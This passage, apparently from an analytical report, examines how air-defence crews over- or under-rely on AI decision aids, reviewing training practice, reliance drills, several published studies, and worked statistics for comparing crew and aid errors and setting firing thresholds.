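The rule worked on all the older tracks but failed on eight of the recent ones, so it is outdated. A crew that followed it would have rejected seven correct recommendations to fire, and all seven would appear in a log as under-reliance.

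Telling the crew to trust the aid would be a poor substitute for changing the rule. In two recent cases, the aid recommended firing at camera drones, which is a minor mistake. The same mistake could be fatal if the slow track were a helicopter.

The one shared error involved an attack drone that circled the base first, as the camera drones usually did. The crew would have held fire under the rule, and the aid also recommended holding fire. An analyst who looked only at cases where the rule and the aid disagreed would have missed this error.

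The commander could issue a temporary rule that allows fire from 3 km, which would give the crew about 77 seconds. The analyst should then replay all 60 tracks, including the older ones, under the new rule, because a larger firing zone may include more harmless objects.

The aid can also be out of date. In the ship-defence scenario in Cruz and colleagues' study, a destroyer has met several drone swarms, none of them hostile. A smaller swarm approaches, the aid does not classify it as a threat because of the earlier ones, and the swarm attacks. A crew with a stricter written rule, or simply low trust in the aid, might have saved the ship. Cruz and colleagues also consider an enemy who sends harmless swarms on purpose to train the aid to ignore them. The aid's newest data would then be its most misleading, so the more recent source isn't always better.

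### Programming the aid to follow the CONOPS

Cruz and colleagues' main remedy for conflicting recommendations is to program the aid to follow the current CONOPS and update the two together. They regard agreement between the users and the AI as crucial to reducing most of the risks in their missile scenario.

The proposal has advantages. Disagreement takes time to resolve, and in the earlier illustrative figures it raised the share of late decisions from 6% to 36%. An aid that ignored the rules of engagement would also keep recommending shots the crew had no authority to take.

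The aid's agreement with the crew is evidence that the crew is right only if the aid could have disagreed. If the aid at the invented base applied the same drone rule as the crew, it would recommend holding fire on every attack drone until it came within 1 km. The aid's agreement would make the crew more confident, although nobody had checked the assumption that slow drones carry only cameras. The base would also lose the seven disagreements in the replay, which warned that the rule was out of date, and might not discover the problem until a drone exploded.

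The team also wants the aid to consider users' recommendations before making its own. This too could weaken the check, because the aid's advice would partly repeat what the operator already thought. An operator who had misjudged a track might see the same mistake in the aid's recommendation. Operators sometimes know things the sensors can't detect, such as a radio call from a pilot. It would be safer for them to enter those facts, rather than their recommendations, and let the aid work out what follows.

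The aid should follow doctrine's rules about permission, such as who may authorise a shot and which targets are off limits, but not its factual assumptions, such as what slow drones carry. It should assess what a track is from the sensor data. A sensor fault could still mislead both the crew and the aid.

Time still limits how much disagreement a crew can handle. If the crew has minutes, the aid can show its own assessment alongside the response that doctrine prescribes. If it has only seconds, it probably needs a single recommendation, and the software can record the independent assessment for analysts to study later. The record would not help in the current engagement, but it would keep the evidence needed to correct the rule before the next one.

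### Army and Navy practice

Two forces can use similar equipment very differently. The 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues describes the Army's Patriot units as biased towards the system and the Navy's Aegis crews as biased towards human judgement.

The evidence on the Army is strong. Besides the guidance that made automatic engagement the default, the brief cites criticism that air-defence training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) traces that criticism to the Army's board of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns, which considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

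For the Navy, the brief cites staffing, doctrine and training. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty and emphasised the watchstanders' own responsibility.

The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it can't establish how the Navy had trained that crew. This weakens the brief's use of the Vincennes as an example of a crew that was trained to be sceptical and still made a fatal mistake. Hawley and colleagues report that the Navy reconsidered its training because of the Vincennes. After more than ten years of research, it concluded that Aegis training must develop adaptive decision-making (the ability to handle situations that the drills don't cover) and must prepare teams as well as individuals. This suggests that its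 earlier training had not done enough of either.

The manual's warning also concerned one source of data, not the system's engagement advice. When an aircraft gave no IFF reply, the crew was to send as many aircraft as possible to look at it. If time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew could follow that instruction exactly and shoot down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. If an aid recommended holding fire because the aircraft was flying like a friendly one, and the crew fired anyway, the override would look like distrust in the log, although the cause was a written rule. Current Aegis doctrine may differ, but the example shows why an analyst needs to read the rule for short deadlines as well as the general warnings.

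The brief concludes that both approaches carry a risk of accidents, and a handful of shootdowns can't establish which is safer. The comparison does support checking how each unit uses an aid. Test results from an Aegis crew, with several people identifying each track, may not apply to a smaller crew under orders to leave the system in automatic.

### What crews need to know

Training for an aid has to teach operators how to use the console, when the aid is likely to be wrong, and how to judge a track without it. A crew can be good at one of these skills and poor at the others, so the analyst should test each skill separately.

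Drills are a sensible way to teach console skills such as changing modes or putting a launcher on standby. But Hawley and colleagues warn that a trainee could pass every individual task and still have no idea how to fight an air battle. Their comparison of training times suggests that US Patriot crews had little chance to learn more than the routine:

| Position | Approximate time to qualify |
|---|---|
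| US Patriot officer | 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US en-route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

More than half of the US enlisted operators' 19-week course dealt with maintenance, while Israeli crews trained only on air battle operations. The figures are not fully comparable, because the Israeli total includes general officer training and long periods of unit service, and the US figures are estimates from conversations with experts. The comparison covers only training time, so it does not establish that the Israeli crews made fewer mistakes. Hawley and colleagues think the gap is large enough to need investigation, but they do not claim that either benchmark is the right length.

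Hawley and colleagues, drawing on Lee and See, recommend teaching operators how reliable the system should be, what causes its errors, and which situations make them more likely. A Patriot operator, for example, would need to know that a descending aircraft could resemble an anti-radiation missile.

Crews may learn a list of old failures and still not recognise a new one. The Defense Science Board wanted training to include surprises that crews had not been briefed on. Hawley and colleagues warned in 2006 that adding the Iraq incidents to training would not be enough, because they were only examples of what could go wrong. Eleven years later, Hawley reported that the Army had added similar incidents and was teaching operators to query the system about its classifications. Yet errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the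 script.

By then the Army had accepted that Patriot was not always right and had increased oversight of engagement decisions. It had not substantially lengthened the training, and most changes were additions to older courses. Routine personnel moves also took operators out of the job before they became fully proficient. Hawley's account dates from 2017, so an analyst assessing a Patriot unit today would need current course records.

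Judging a track without the aid is the hardest skill to maintain, because operators get little practice at it in normal work with the aid. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who argues that automated filtering can keep experts from seeing information they need for a decision. It can also stop beginners from learning which patterns in the data matter. The report leaves open whether operators should first learn on a less automated system.

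A simple test is to hide the aid's recommendation in some exercises and see whether the crew can identify the tracks from the sensor data in the time available. If they can't, warning them about the aid's weaknesses may do little good. They will know its advice could be wrong but have no better answer, so they may hesitate, reject good advice or follow the aid anyway.

### Practising with an aid that fails

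Experiments support letting operators experience an aid's failures during training, although the benefit can be narrow. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced failures in which the aid gave no alarm for a fault. The others were only told that failures might occur.

Participants who had experienced missed alarms were less complacent about the alarms and made fewer errors of omission, but they were no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses and made no fewer errors of commission. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on diagnoses. Even so, exercises in which a real missile fails to appear on the display may teach a crew to look for missing tracks without teaching them to question a false identification like the one in the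 Tornado shootdown. Crews need practice with that kind of error as well. In related experiments, practice with false diagnoses reduced complacency but did not remove the risk entirely.

The timing of failures matters too. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. They found that failures affected participants more than good performance did. A trainer who includes many more failures than the real aid produces could therefore leave operators too distrustful.

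Merely pointing out an aid's weaknesses may also cause under-reliance, as *To Err Is AI!* (2024) warns. Participants in the study examined an AI system for faults. The researchers had expected this to help participants rely on the system appropriately, but the results did not support that expectation.

Explaining how the aid works seems more promising. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, instructions about simple features of the algorithm substantially improved the joint performance of people and automation, but showing a valid confidence measure with each piece of advice did not. For a battle-management aid, a short lesson on which flight profiles it tends to confuse might be more useful than a confidence percentage beside each recommendation, but this would need testing with military crews.

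Operators may also fail to notice when an aid gets better or worse. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants received immediate feedback on their performance while the aid's reliability changed. The aid's initial reliability affected their trust, but their trust did not follow the later changes. Trainers should therefore tell crews what a software update has changed and let them practise with the new version before they use it on duty.

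These experiments do not show how long the benefits of training last. An improvement in a laboratory session is weak evidence of how a crew will perform six months into a deployment, particularly if the aid has been right every day since the training. Without better evidence, a force should retest crews at intervals and use the results to decide how often they need more practice.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a "reliance drill" that could serve as a retest. An investigator makes an AI system give deliberately bad advice, and users who accept it may be over-reliant. A crew that rejected everything would pass, so a military version should mix right and wrong recommendations and count how often crews reject the right ones and accept the wrong ones. It should run on a simulator, away from live launchers. In 2006, Israeli Patriot crews had to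 pass periodic hands-on exams, and anyone who failed automatically came off alert duty. The drill would fit well into such an exam.

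## Measuring how far operators over-rely and under-rely

An analyst can calculate two rates from a drill that mixes right and wrong recommendations. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that operators follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right ones that they reject. The rates have different denominators, so a crew can have high rates of both.

Simpler figures can hide both problems. Suppose four crews each receive 100 recommendations, 90 of them right and 10 wrong:

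| Crew | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Agreement with the aid | Correct decisions | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 80% | 100% | 11% |
| C | 85 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 6% |
| D | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0% |

Crews A, B and C agree with the aid equally often, although A makes no mistakes and B follows every piece of bad advice, so the agreement rate doesn't measure over-reliance. The number of correct decisions doesn't measure it either, because C and D both get 90 right, but D never catches an error by the aid. The more reliable the aid is, the less its errors affect the average, so a crew that checks nothing can still score very well.

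### Recording the first judgement

The table counts acceptance, which does not prove reliance. A test can separate the two in three steps:

1. Show the operator a track with its sensor data but no recommendation, and record their decision.
2. Show a recommendation that the tester knows to be right or wrong.
3. Record the final decision and how long it took. If the deadline passes, record a late decision, not a rejection.

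When the only choices are to fire or hold fire, there are four possible combinations:

| First judgement | Advice | What the final decision can show |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance, if the operator switches |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance, if the operator does not switch |
| Right | Right | Little about reliance, because they already agreed |
| Wrong | Wrong | Little about reliance, but possibly a common-cause failure |

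Analysts should calculate the over-reliance rate from the first row and the under-reliance rate from the second. They should separately count trials in which the operator and the aid agreed from the start.

Asking for a first judgement may change the behaviour that the test is meant to measure. Operators who have committed themselves may defend their answer, or they may study the track more carefully than they would on duty. A second design avoids this by giving some operators no advice and others advice from the start. Let e₀ be the error rate without advice and e₁ the error rate with wrong advice. If wrong advice never helps anyone, the share of otherwise correct decisions that it spoils is

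(e₁ − e₀) / (1 − e₀)

If wrong advice raises the error rate from 20% to 36%, it has turned a fifth of the decisions that would have been correct into errors. If right advice lowers the error rate from 20% to 12%, operators have failed to use it in 60% of the cases where they needed it. This design measures groups, so it cannot be used to identify which operators need more practice.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues included a no-advice condition of this kind in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*. In the study, 81 Australian officer cadets each watched 12 video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot with a simulated remote weapon. Some clips carried labels like those an AI vision tool would add, either correct or incorrect, and others had no labels. The labels made no detectable difference to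 the decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets were confident enough in what they could see to decide without relying on the labels. Air-defence operators see only a track, so they may depend on a label much more. The labels also only named objects and did not recommend whether to fire.

Neither design covers omissions unless the tester includes some tracks on which the aid wrongly gives no recommendation, and compares how often operators with and without the aid miss them.

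### How many wrong recommendations a test needs

Suppose operators reject all 60 wrong recommendations in a test. Their true over-reliance rate could still be about 5%, because operators with that rate would get through 60 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. In general, after n trials with no failures, the upper 95% limit p on the true rate satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly p = 3/n:

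| Trials with no failures | The true rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

Only trials in which the operator could over-rely or under-rely count towards n. Over-reliance is possible when the aid is wrong and the operator alone would have been right. If operators working alone are right 80% of the time, it takes 75 wrong recommendations to get 60 such trials. An aid that is right 95% of the time would need about 1,500 tracks to produce that many errors naturally. Trials that allow under-reliance can also be scarce, because these operators alone would be wrong in only one in five of the cases where the aid is right.

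Testers can include more wrong advice than the aid would really give. But, as in training, too many failures can make operators distrustful, and the test will then understate how much they over-rely on the aid when on duty. It is better to recruit more operators and show each only one or two errors among mostly good recommendations.

Using more operators also makes the trials more independent. One careless person may fail several times, so ten trials from each of six people provide less information than one trial from each of 60. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per person and r is the correlation between one person's results. With ten trials each and a correlation of 0.2, 60 trials provide about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate when no failures are observed rises from 5%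 to about 13%.

If some failures do occur, the result should still be reported with a range. Three failures in 60 independent trials is a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. Comparisons need even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new display has cut over-reliance from 20% to 10%, a tester needs about 200 opportunities to fail with each display.

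### The aircraft-identification experiments

Two linked experiments have used the first-judgement method on a military task. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more, which were partly hidden.

After each answer, participants usually saw an identification from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training, and they chose at random whether its advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

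Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave this task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They measured how often people changed their answers and compared this with an index of each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. After AI advice, the chance of switching was 20% for people with the lowest scores on the index, 25% for those with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

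The curve is limited evidence about over-reliance because it counts a switch whether the respondent corrected a wrong answer or was misled. A higher rate could therefore mean better or worse use of advice. The sample also included few real experts, as only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly.

People who identified all five practice aircraft correctly switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got all five wrong, which is a sensible response to feedback. But the average participant got only 2.65 of the five right, when guessing would give 2.5, so many participants had little judgement of their own for the advice to override.

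In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course, offering a tiny course bonus, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main analysis used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

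| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Wrong advice followed, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Right advice rejected, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Predicted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Average trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

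Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and had better-calibrated trust, possibly because of their training. They found no significant difference in algorithm aversion.

### Reading the West Point figures

The denominator of the 3.9% includes trials with right advice, so the figure is not the chance that a cadet followed wrong advice. The model's 8.3% is closer to an over-reliance rate. The 95% interval is 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the groups still differ clearly.

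The 44.4% is harder to use because it is unclear which trials it covers. The paper says it selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals look too large for that. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which makes roughly 520 easier rounds with advice. The 516 trials analysed therefore appear to include nearly all of these, whether or not the AI contradicted the cadet.

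The study counts advice as followed only if the participant switched answers. If the advice was right in about half of the 516 trials, the 229 recorded rejections make up almost 90% of those trials. But cadets who could identify 77% of the practice aircraft would seldom have needed to switch, so many of these "rejections" probably came from cadets who had already given the answer the AI recommended.

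The study's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias depends on this way of counting. A true under-reliance rate would use only the trials in which the cadet's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, but the published percentages do not separate those trials. Even then, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, a cadet might keep the first answer out of self-confidence rather than distrust of the AI.

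The over-reliance figures have a similar problem, but it makes them too low. Some participants who received wrong advice had already made the same mistake, so the advice could not mislead them. The cadets were probably right more often before they saw the advice, so it had more chances to mislead them. Correcting for this would widen the gap between the groups.

Skill could explain part of that gap. The comparison group scored barely above chance during practice, and people who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer. The model adjusts for practice scores, but a score based on five aircraft is only a rough measure of skill.

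The claim about calibration is also hard to test with this design. The advice was right about half the time, no better than chance, regardless of how the researchers described its source. Participants who ignored it would have lost nothing on average. Cadets switched more often after advice from a well-tested source than from one still in testing (8.5% of the time versus 4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets used the description sensibly, but it did not predict whether the advice was right.

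The paper reports switching rates inconsistently, with 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in its summary tables but 6.5% and 11.6% in its text. Including the rounds without advice, when nobody could switch, would explain only a small part of the difference. In both versions, cadets switched a little more than half as often as the public, so that comparison is safer to quote than either set of rates.

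The groups differed in other ways too. The public survey took place in 2022, three years before the cadets', and AI tools became much more familiar in between. The cadets were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The groups' results do differ, but these other differences make the cause uncertain. The rates shouldn't go into a failure tree for an air-defence crew, because the participants were not trained operators of such a system and they classified aircraft in a survey that took the cadets a median of 12 minutes.

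### Comparing an AI adviser with a human one

Some experiments define algorithm aversion by comparison with a human adviser. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real AI targeting aid. According to its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

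Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the aid. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. He found no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

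The sample is much larger than West Point's and consists of military personnel, so the result seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever an AI proposes. But it does not provide an under-reliance rate. Refusing a strike is under-reliance only if the recommendation was right, and participants could also have trusted the human officers too much. If they accepted bad advice from both sources, but slightly less often from the AI, the comparison would still look like aversion to AI.

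The preference for human advice also varies between studies. At West Point, cadets switched about equally often for the AI and the human analyst. In the nine-country study, people switched most often for a well-tested human, but they preferred the AI when the adviser was still in testing. To find out whether its crews over-rely on an aid, a force should therefore compare their decisions with the correct answers, and compare the aid with human advisers separately.

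### What trust questionnaires can and cannot measure

Questionnaires are cheaper than tests with planted errors but can't replace them, as the West Point experiment shows. The cadets and the public had similar average trust scores (0.61 and 0.59), yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. In the statistical model, a participant's trust score did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice.

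Even the small difference in trust is less certain than it looks. The paper calls it highly significant, but the test counts each person's score ten times, once for every aircraft they saw. Counting each person once would reduce the test statistic from about 5.5 to about 1.7, below the usual threshold for significance.

Cadets and the public also differed in ways that the average scores don't show. The score combines responses to seven statements about AI in general, such as whether it is exciting, dangerous or sinister. Cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but more worried about its dangers. When asked whether AI is more accurate than humans, cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, while members of the public who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 points. Of the seven statements, this one is the closest to asking whether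 an aid will be right, yet the two groups' overall scores were almost the same.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied what raises or lowers stated trust among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In October 2023, the officers read descriptions of imaginary AI technologies in a large war and rated their trust in each on a five-point scale. The survey randomly varied nine features, including precision, degree of human control, civilian casualties and regulation. This design, known as a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the ratings.

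On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Civilian casualties had the largest effect, with the worst outcome lowering trust by 0.31 compared with the mildest.

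These ratings appear to measure whether the officers found a system acceptable as well as whether they expected it to work. An aid can be right about a track whether or not an international body regulates it. The officers read about the casualties in advance, whereas an operator has to decide before they are known. The officers never received a recommendation to accept or reject, so the experiment provides no evidence of over-reliance or under-reliance. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve technologies they do not trust.

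The officers rated the same description before and after the main survey, and their answers agreed 87% of the time. This check is worth copying because, without something like it, an analyst cannot tell a change in trust from an inconsistent answer.

US Army researchers have been trying to build a questionnaire to measure soldiers' trust in AI weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop exercise to live firing. They argue that existing trust scales are too general for combat and that researchers validated them mainly on civilians or on young military personnel with little operational experience. Their own questions covered topics such as avoiding friendly fire and whether soldiers would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy".

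The first version of the questionnaire did not work well. Mezzacappa and colleagues used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. One group was about following the mission plan and another was about the danger of the device, but the answers to a further group ran opposite to what the wording suggested. They concluded that the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust", partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. An analyst should be equally cautious about any new trust score that has not been checked in a similar way.

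A more concrete approach is to ask soldiers how certain an AI must be before they will act on its output. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) describes two Army surveys that did this. One asked 22 soldiers what percentage certainty they would require for three types of target (a human, a four-legged robot and a vehicle) at different stages of an attack. The other, a pilot with 10 soldiers, compared two rules of engagement. "Weapons tight" generally allows fire only at targets identified as hostile, while "weapons free" allows fire at anything not identified as friendly.

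An analyst can compare an operator's stated threshold with their behaviour. A soldier who asks for 95% confidence but accepts advice at 70% in an exercise may be over-relying under pressure, or may have given an unrealistic answer on the form. The threshold a force should want depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A threshold is meaningful only if the aid's percentages are accurate, so that advice with 90% confidence is right about nine times in ten.

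The samples are too small to set a standard. If soldiers' answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average would have a margin of error of about 9 points with 22 soldiers and about 14 points with 10. Margins that wide could easily obscure the difference between asking for 80% and 90% confidence.

The most useful question about trust in a battle-management aid is probably how well the operator expects it to do a specific task. Before a test block, the tester could ask, "Of the next 20 aircraft identifications, how many will the aid get right?" and ask the same about ballistic missiles. If the aid gets 16 aircraft right, an operator who expected 19 trusts it too much with aircraft, and one who expected 10 trusts it too little. An operator who expected 16 has well-calibrated trust. If they still reject correct advice, the analyst should look for a restrictive rule, a lack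 of time or too much confidence in their own first judgement.

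## Comparing human failures with AI failures

Whether an operator should follow an aid that will get 16 of 20 aircraft right depends on how many of the 20 the operator would have got right alone, and on whether the operator and the aid make mistakes on the same aircraft.

### What makes the comparison fair

Analysts should test the crew and the aid on the same tracks. Some tracks are much harder than others, so comparing an aid's score on its developer's test set with a crew's record in a demanding exercise mostly measures how the test set differs from the exercise. Using the same tracks also shows which ones both got wrong.

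The crew and the aid should have the same information and the same deadline. If the crew can hear a pilot's radio call and the aid has only radar data, the result partly measures the value of the radio. A late decision should count as whatever the system does by default.

The analyst should count false and missed engagements separately. If 100 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, an aid that never recommended firing would be 90% accurate even though it missed all 100 hostile tracks.

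A complete comparison covers the crew alone, the aid alone and the two together, but researchers often leave out the aid alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 measured differences between people working with and without generative AI, and only 171 of these came with a result for the AI alone. Without that result, an analyst can establish that the crew performs better with the aid, but not that the two together perform better than the aid alone.

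### A thousand tracks

Suppose a force tracks 1,000 objects, of which 100 are hostile. The aid flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 2% of the others. The crew, working without the aid, flags 85% of the hostile tracks and 5% of the others. These figures are invented, and they assume that the force fires at every track that meets the rule in the first column:

| Rule for firing | Missed engagements | False engagements |
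|---|---|---|
| The crew flags the track | 15 | 45 |
| The aid flags the track | 5 | 18 |
| Both flag it, with independent errors | 19 | 1 |
| Both flag it, but half the aid's false flags also mislead the crew | 19 | 9 |
| Either flags it, with independent errors | 1 | 62 |

If the errors are independent, the crew and the aid both flag about 81% of the hostile tracks (95% × 85%), so about 19 get through. They both flag 0.1% of the harmless tracks (2% × 5%), or about one track in 900.

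The aid makes fewer errors of both kinds than the crew, so the table gives no reason to prefer the crew working alone. It is less clear whether the crew adds anything to the aid. If a missed engagement and a false one are equally harmful, the aid alone makes 23 errors and the agreement rule about 20, so the crew's check helps a little. But if half the aid's false flags also mislead the crew, the agreement rule makes 28 errors, and the force would do better without the check. An analyst who knew only the four percentages for the aid and the crew could not tell whether the check helped or hurt.

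### Putting a number on common causes

A common-cause failure, in which the crew and the aid are wrong together, has to appear in the failure tree as one event. The analyst then needs to estimate how often it happens.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the formula for the chance that both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = a × c + r × √(a(1 − a) × c(1 − c))

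Here a is the aid's error rate, c is the crew's, and r is the correlation between their errors. On harmless tracks, a is 0.02 and c is 0.05. If r is zero, the aid and the crew both wrongly flag about one track in 900. If r is 0.1, they both flag between three and four, and if r is 0.3, about nine. A correlation of 0.3 therefore means about ten times as many harmless objects that both would fire at as when their errors are uncorrelated.

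Small tests can easily miss errors that the aid and the crew share. If half the aid's false flags also misled the crew, more than a third of tests with 100 harmless tracks would still record no shared false flag.

Common causes affect misses differently. Suppose the crew misses all five hostile tracks that the aid misses. Total misses fall from 19 to 15 under the agreement rule, because a track that both miss counts only once. Misses rise from one to five under the rule that either may fire. A common cause is harmful when the force relies on one party to catch the other's mistake.

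This bears on how much safety credit a force gives an aid for human involvement. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, describe how the Navy certifies weapons. A software function that could cause serious harm needs a detailed code check, which they consider impractical for machine learning. If designers add human involvement, the function gets a lower rating and no longer needs the check. The lower rating is justified only to the extent that the crew catches the aid's errors. In the example, the crew removes 17 of the aid's 18 false engagements if errors are independent, but only nine if half the false flags mislead the crew.

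### When to override the aid

When the aid flags a track as hostile but the crew judges it harmless, the chance that it is hostile is about 45%. Among the 1,000 tracks, this disagreement occurs with about 14 hostile ones (95% × 15% of 100) and 17 harmless ones (2% × 95% of 900), so about 14 of the 31 disputed tracks are hostile.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all tracks that are hostile. If only ten of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, and the crew and the aid are as accurate as before, the same disagreement occurs on about 1.4 hostile tracks and 19 harmless ones. The chance that such a track is hostile then falls to 7%.

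The calculation is quicker in odds. The aid's flag multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5. The crew's judgement that it is harmless multiplies them by 0.15 / 0.95, or about 0.16. Together they multiply the odds by 7.5. When 10% of tracks are hostile, the starting odds are 1 to 9, so the final odds are 7.5 to 9. The same method gives the other combinations:

| Aid's judgement | Crew's judgement | Chance of a hostile if 10% of tracks are hostile | If 1% are hostile |
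|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Hostile | 99% | 89% |
| Hostile | Not hostile | 45% | 7% |
| Not hostile | Hostile | 9% | 0.9% |
| Not hostile | Not hostile | 0.1% | Less than 0.01% |

The table assumes that the crew and the aid make errors independently. If half the aid's false flags also mislead the crew, agreement is weaker evidence, and the chance that a track is hostile when both consider it hostile falls from 99% to 90%. The crew's dissent is also weaker evidence because it catches fewer false flags, so the chance that a track is hostile when the crew rejects the aid's flag rises from 45% to 61%. In the quieter airspace, the chance that a track is hostile when both consider it hostile falls from 89% to 45%, so such a track would probably be harmless.

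Nobody in an engagement knows the base rate exactly, and a crew can get it badly wrong. The Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so in effect they took the base rate for unidentified aircraft to be close to 100%. A crew's own rates may also change with the base rate, because people who seldom see a hostile track will probably flag fewer tracks, whether hostile or friendly. The 7% is therefore an approximation even if the other figures are right.

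The calculation also treats every track of a given type alike. An operator who has evidence that the averages leave out, such as a radio call, should give that evidence more weight than the table.

### What the two errors cost, and who may decide

A 45% chance of a hostile does not by itself tell the operator whether to fire. Let p be that chance, with F and M again the harm from a false and a missed engagement. Firing risks an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and holding fire risks p × M. Firing therefore does less harm when

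p > F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and the crew should override the aid in the disagreement above. If a false engagement is ten times as harmful as a missed one, the threshold is 91%, and in the quiet airspace the force would hold fire even when the crew and the aid agreed. If a missed engagement is 20 times as harmful as a false one, the threshold is about 5%, and the force should fire on the 7% track despite the crew's doubts.

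Operators are badly placed to set F and M, because they have seconds to act and no authority to decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable to protect a base. Developers also lack that authority, but they can choose the ratio between F and M without noticing. Suppose an engineer makes the aid more sensitive, so that it flags 98% of hostile tracks and 5% of harmless ones. It now misses two hostile tracks instead of five, but flags 45 harmless ones instead of 18. Accepting 27 more false engagements to avoid three misses makes sense only if a miss is more than nine times as harmful as a false engagement. An engineer who picks the most accurate setting has assumed that the two errors are equally harmful.

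The decision belongs to the people accountable for the use of force. In the United States, the President and the Secretary of War are responsible for the standing rules of engagement, which commanders may supplement within limits. The area air defence commander's plan sets the criteria for identifying tracks. Kahn and colleagues treat the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted from Lavender as part of Israel's rules of engagement, which also places responsibility with those accountable for the use of force. The law of war limits the decision too, because it forbids some attacks regardless of the numbers.

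Commanders seldom express these judgements as a ratio. An analyst can ask how many false engagements a commander would accept to prevent one missed engagement, and should ask separately about ballistic missiles, drones and crewed aircraft. If nobody with authority will answer, the analyst can still report the ratio at which the best rule changes. In the example, requiring agreement is better than following the aid alone when a false engagement is more than 0.83 times as harmful as a missed one. If half the aid's false flags mislead the crew, that threshold rises to about 1.6.

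### Where the rates come from

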